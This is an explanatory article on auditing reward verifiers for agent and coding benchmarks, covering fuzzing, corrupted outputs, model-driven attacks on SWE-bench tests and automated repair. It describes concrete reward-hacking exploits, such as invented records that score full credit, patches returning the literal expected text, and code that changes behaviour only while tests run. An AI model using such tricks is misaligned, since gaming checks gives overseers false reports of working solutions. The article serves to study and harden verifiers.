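When a grader gives partial credit, the test should instead compare a submission's average reward with the policy's. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark. The agent has to collect trade records from a faulty data source, clean them, and submit them with a summary and a log. An empty data file with a tidy summary and log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

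The scorer compared the number of records with the number stated in the agent's summary and never checked the records' contents. A policy trained with it could earn the same credit without fetching the real data. A blank submission might not have revealed this weakness, because credit depended on a well-formed summary and log. The list of test submissions therefore needs some with the correct format and wrong content, as well as empty ones.

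### Shortcuts that a fixed list misses

Testing a verifier with a fixed list of empty and trivial answers can't reveal a shortcut whose output has to change with the problem, such as listing the eastbound trains in each logic puzzle.

A developer can still test some of these shortcuts by replacing the fixed string with a short script. One script could copy the names of the eastbound trains from each puzzle, and another could turn every visible test into an "if" statement. Each script applies one method to all the tasks, so the coverage calculation works as before. But a developer can only write scripts for methods they have thought of.

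Fuzzing, a standard technique in software testing, searches more widely by automatically generating many altered inputs. Ray starts with tasks that have known answers and alters those answers, for example by giving two contradictory results, omitting the final answer or duplicating a field. A loose and a strict version of a verifier then grade each variant. Any variant that only the loose version accepts is a candidate exploit.

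Math-verify, an open-source checker of mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled as wrong when Ray fuzzed it. In all 10, the correct value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer. Whether accepting these answers is a grading error depends on the format the developer requires. A stricter checker rejected all 60 but could parse only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A developer who tightens a verifier therefore also has to check that it still accepts correct answers in other formats.

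Ray also found that a simple search needed at most two attempts to find an exploit in 94 of 100 maths trials. However, Ray didn't train any language models. The search chose from a fixed pool of templates and the verifier was deliberately faulty, so the figure doesn't predict how quickly a language model would find an exploit.

Corrupting correct outputs is another way to generate test cases. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied this method to graders for 40 scientific computing tasks. A script took each reference solution's outputs and damaged them in known ways, for instance by scaling the numbers, shuffling rows, cutting the file short or filling it with a constant. Thirty-five graders accepted none of the clearly wrong outputs whose errors exceeded the grader's stated precision. Four accepted numbers that were too far off, and one gave full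 reward when the script replaced the requested locations with a marker for undefined values, because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum of each table.

Rajan had also used language models to attack the same graders directly, and those attacks exploited none of these five weaknesses. Neither method can replace the other, because a model that searches for shortcuts and a script that damages correct outputs can find different faults.

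### Stronger models find more exploits

Some exploits require programming skill and knowledge of a particular task. To find them, a developer can ask a capable model to attack the verifier. Rajan did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model writes a patch for a reported bug in a real software project and the patch is graded with the project's tests.

The attacking model received the bug report, the tests that had to pass and the first 30 lines of the correct patch. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the passing patches and the correct patch on the same inputs and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the correct one. One accepted patch returned the literal text that the test expected, and another changed its behaviour only when particular test functions were running.

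| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so the share of hackable tasks depends on the attacker as well as the verifier. An audit that uses a weaker model than the policy could miss exploits that the policy will find, and a verifier that passes today may need another audit for the next model.

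The 57.8% figure probably overstates the risk in training, because a policy doesn't receive part of the correct patch. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, since a bug can have several valid fixes. The last column is stricter, because it counts only differences on cases that the bug report describes.

Withholding the correct patch also led Sonnet 5.5 to write correct fixes when it had been asked to cheat. This happened in 28 of its 91 passing patches, because the shortest patch that passed the tests was often the real solution. An audit that counted all 91 as exploits would have wrongly treated those 28 as grading errors.

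An attack also measures what the tests allow, not what a policy usually writes. Rajan ran 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from the training data of an existing coding agent. A model reviewed the differences in behaviour and classified 6.9% of the patches as wrong. In another public set of rewarded answers, the figure was 2.3%. People didn't check these classifications, but both rates are far below the share of tasks that an attacker could exploit.

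Most of the exploits in this audit were specific to one task, but an agent could learn the general method of writing patches that handle only the tested cases. Testing a verifier with a fixed list of trivial answers can't measure that risk.

### Checking an automatic repair

Once an audit finds an exploit, a language model can write a new test to block it. Rajan found that such tests often reject the correct patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on that patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some had ordinary faults, such as a wrong import path, and others required behaviour the software was never meant to have.

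Adding a faulty test can do more harm than leaving the weak ones in place. If the new test rejects every correct patch, the model can earn a reward only through exploits that still pass.

Running each new test on the correct patch catches these mistakes, but it doesn't show that the test blocks the exploit. Rajan first used a language-model judge to check that. Among tests that accepted the correct patch, the judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that could be settled by running the code, because those tests also accepted the exploit. In a run without the correct-patch check, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

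A repair therefore works only if the correct patch passes the new test and the exploit fails it. Rajan later applied both checks to 324 wrong patches from the coding agent's training data and obtained a working test for 290 of them.

Other researchers have automated both attack and repair. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Rajan, Zhong and colleagues used one agent to attack tasks, another to repair them and a third to solve them honestly. They found exploits in 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks. Zeng and colleagues used a similar system in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), reducing Claude Opus 5's attack success on a set of terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. The remaining 12.1% could still matter in training, where a policy makes many more attempts than an auditor.
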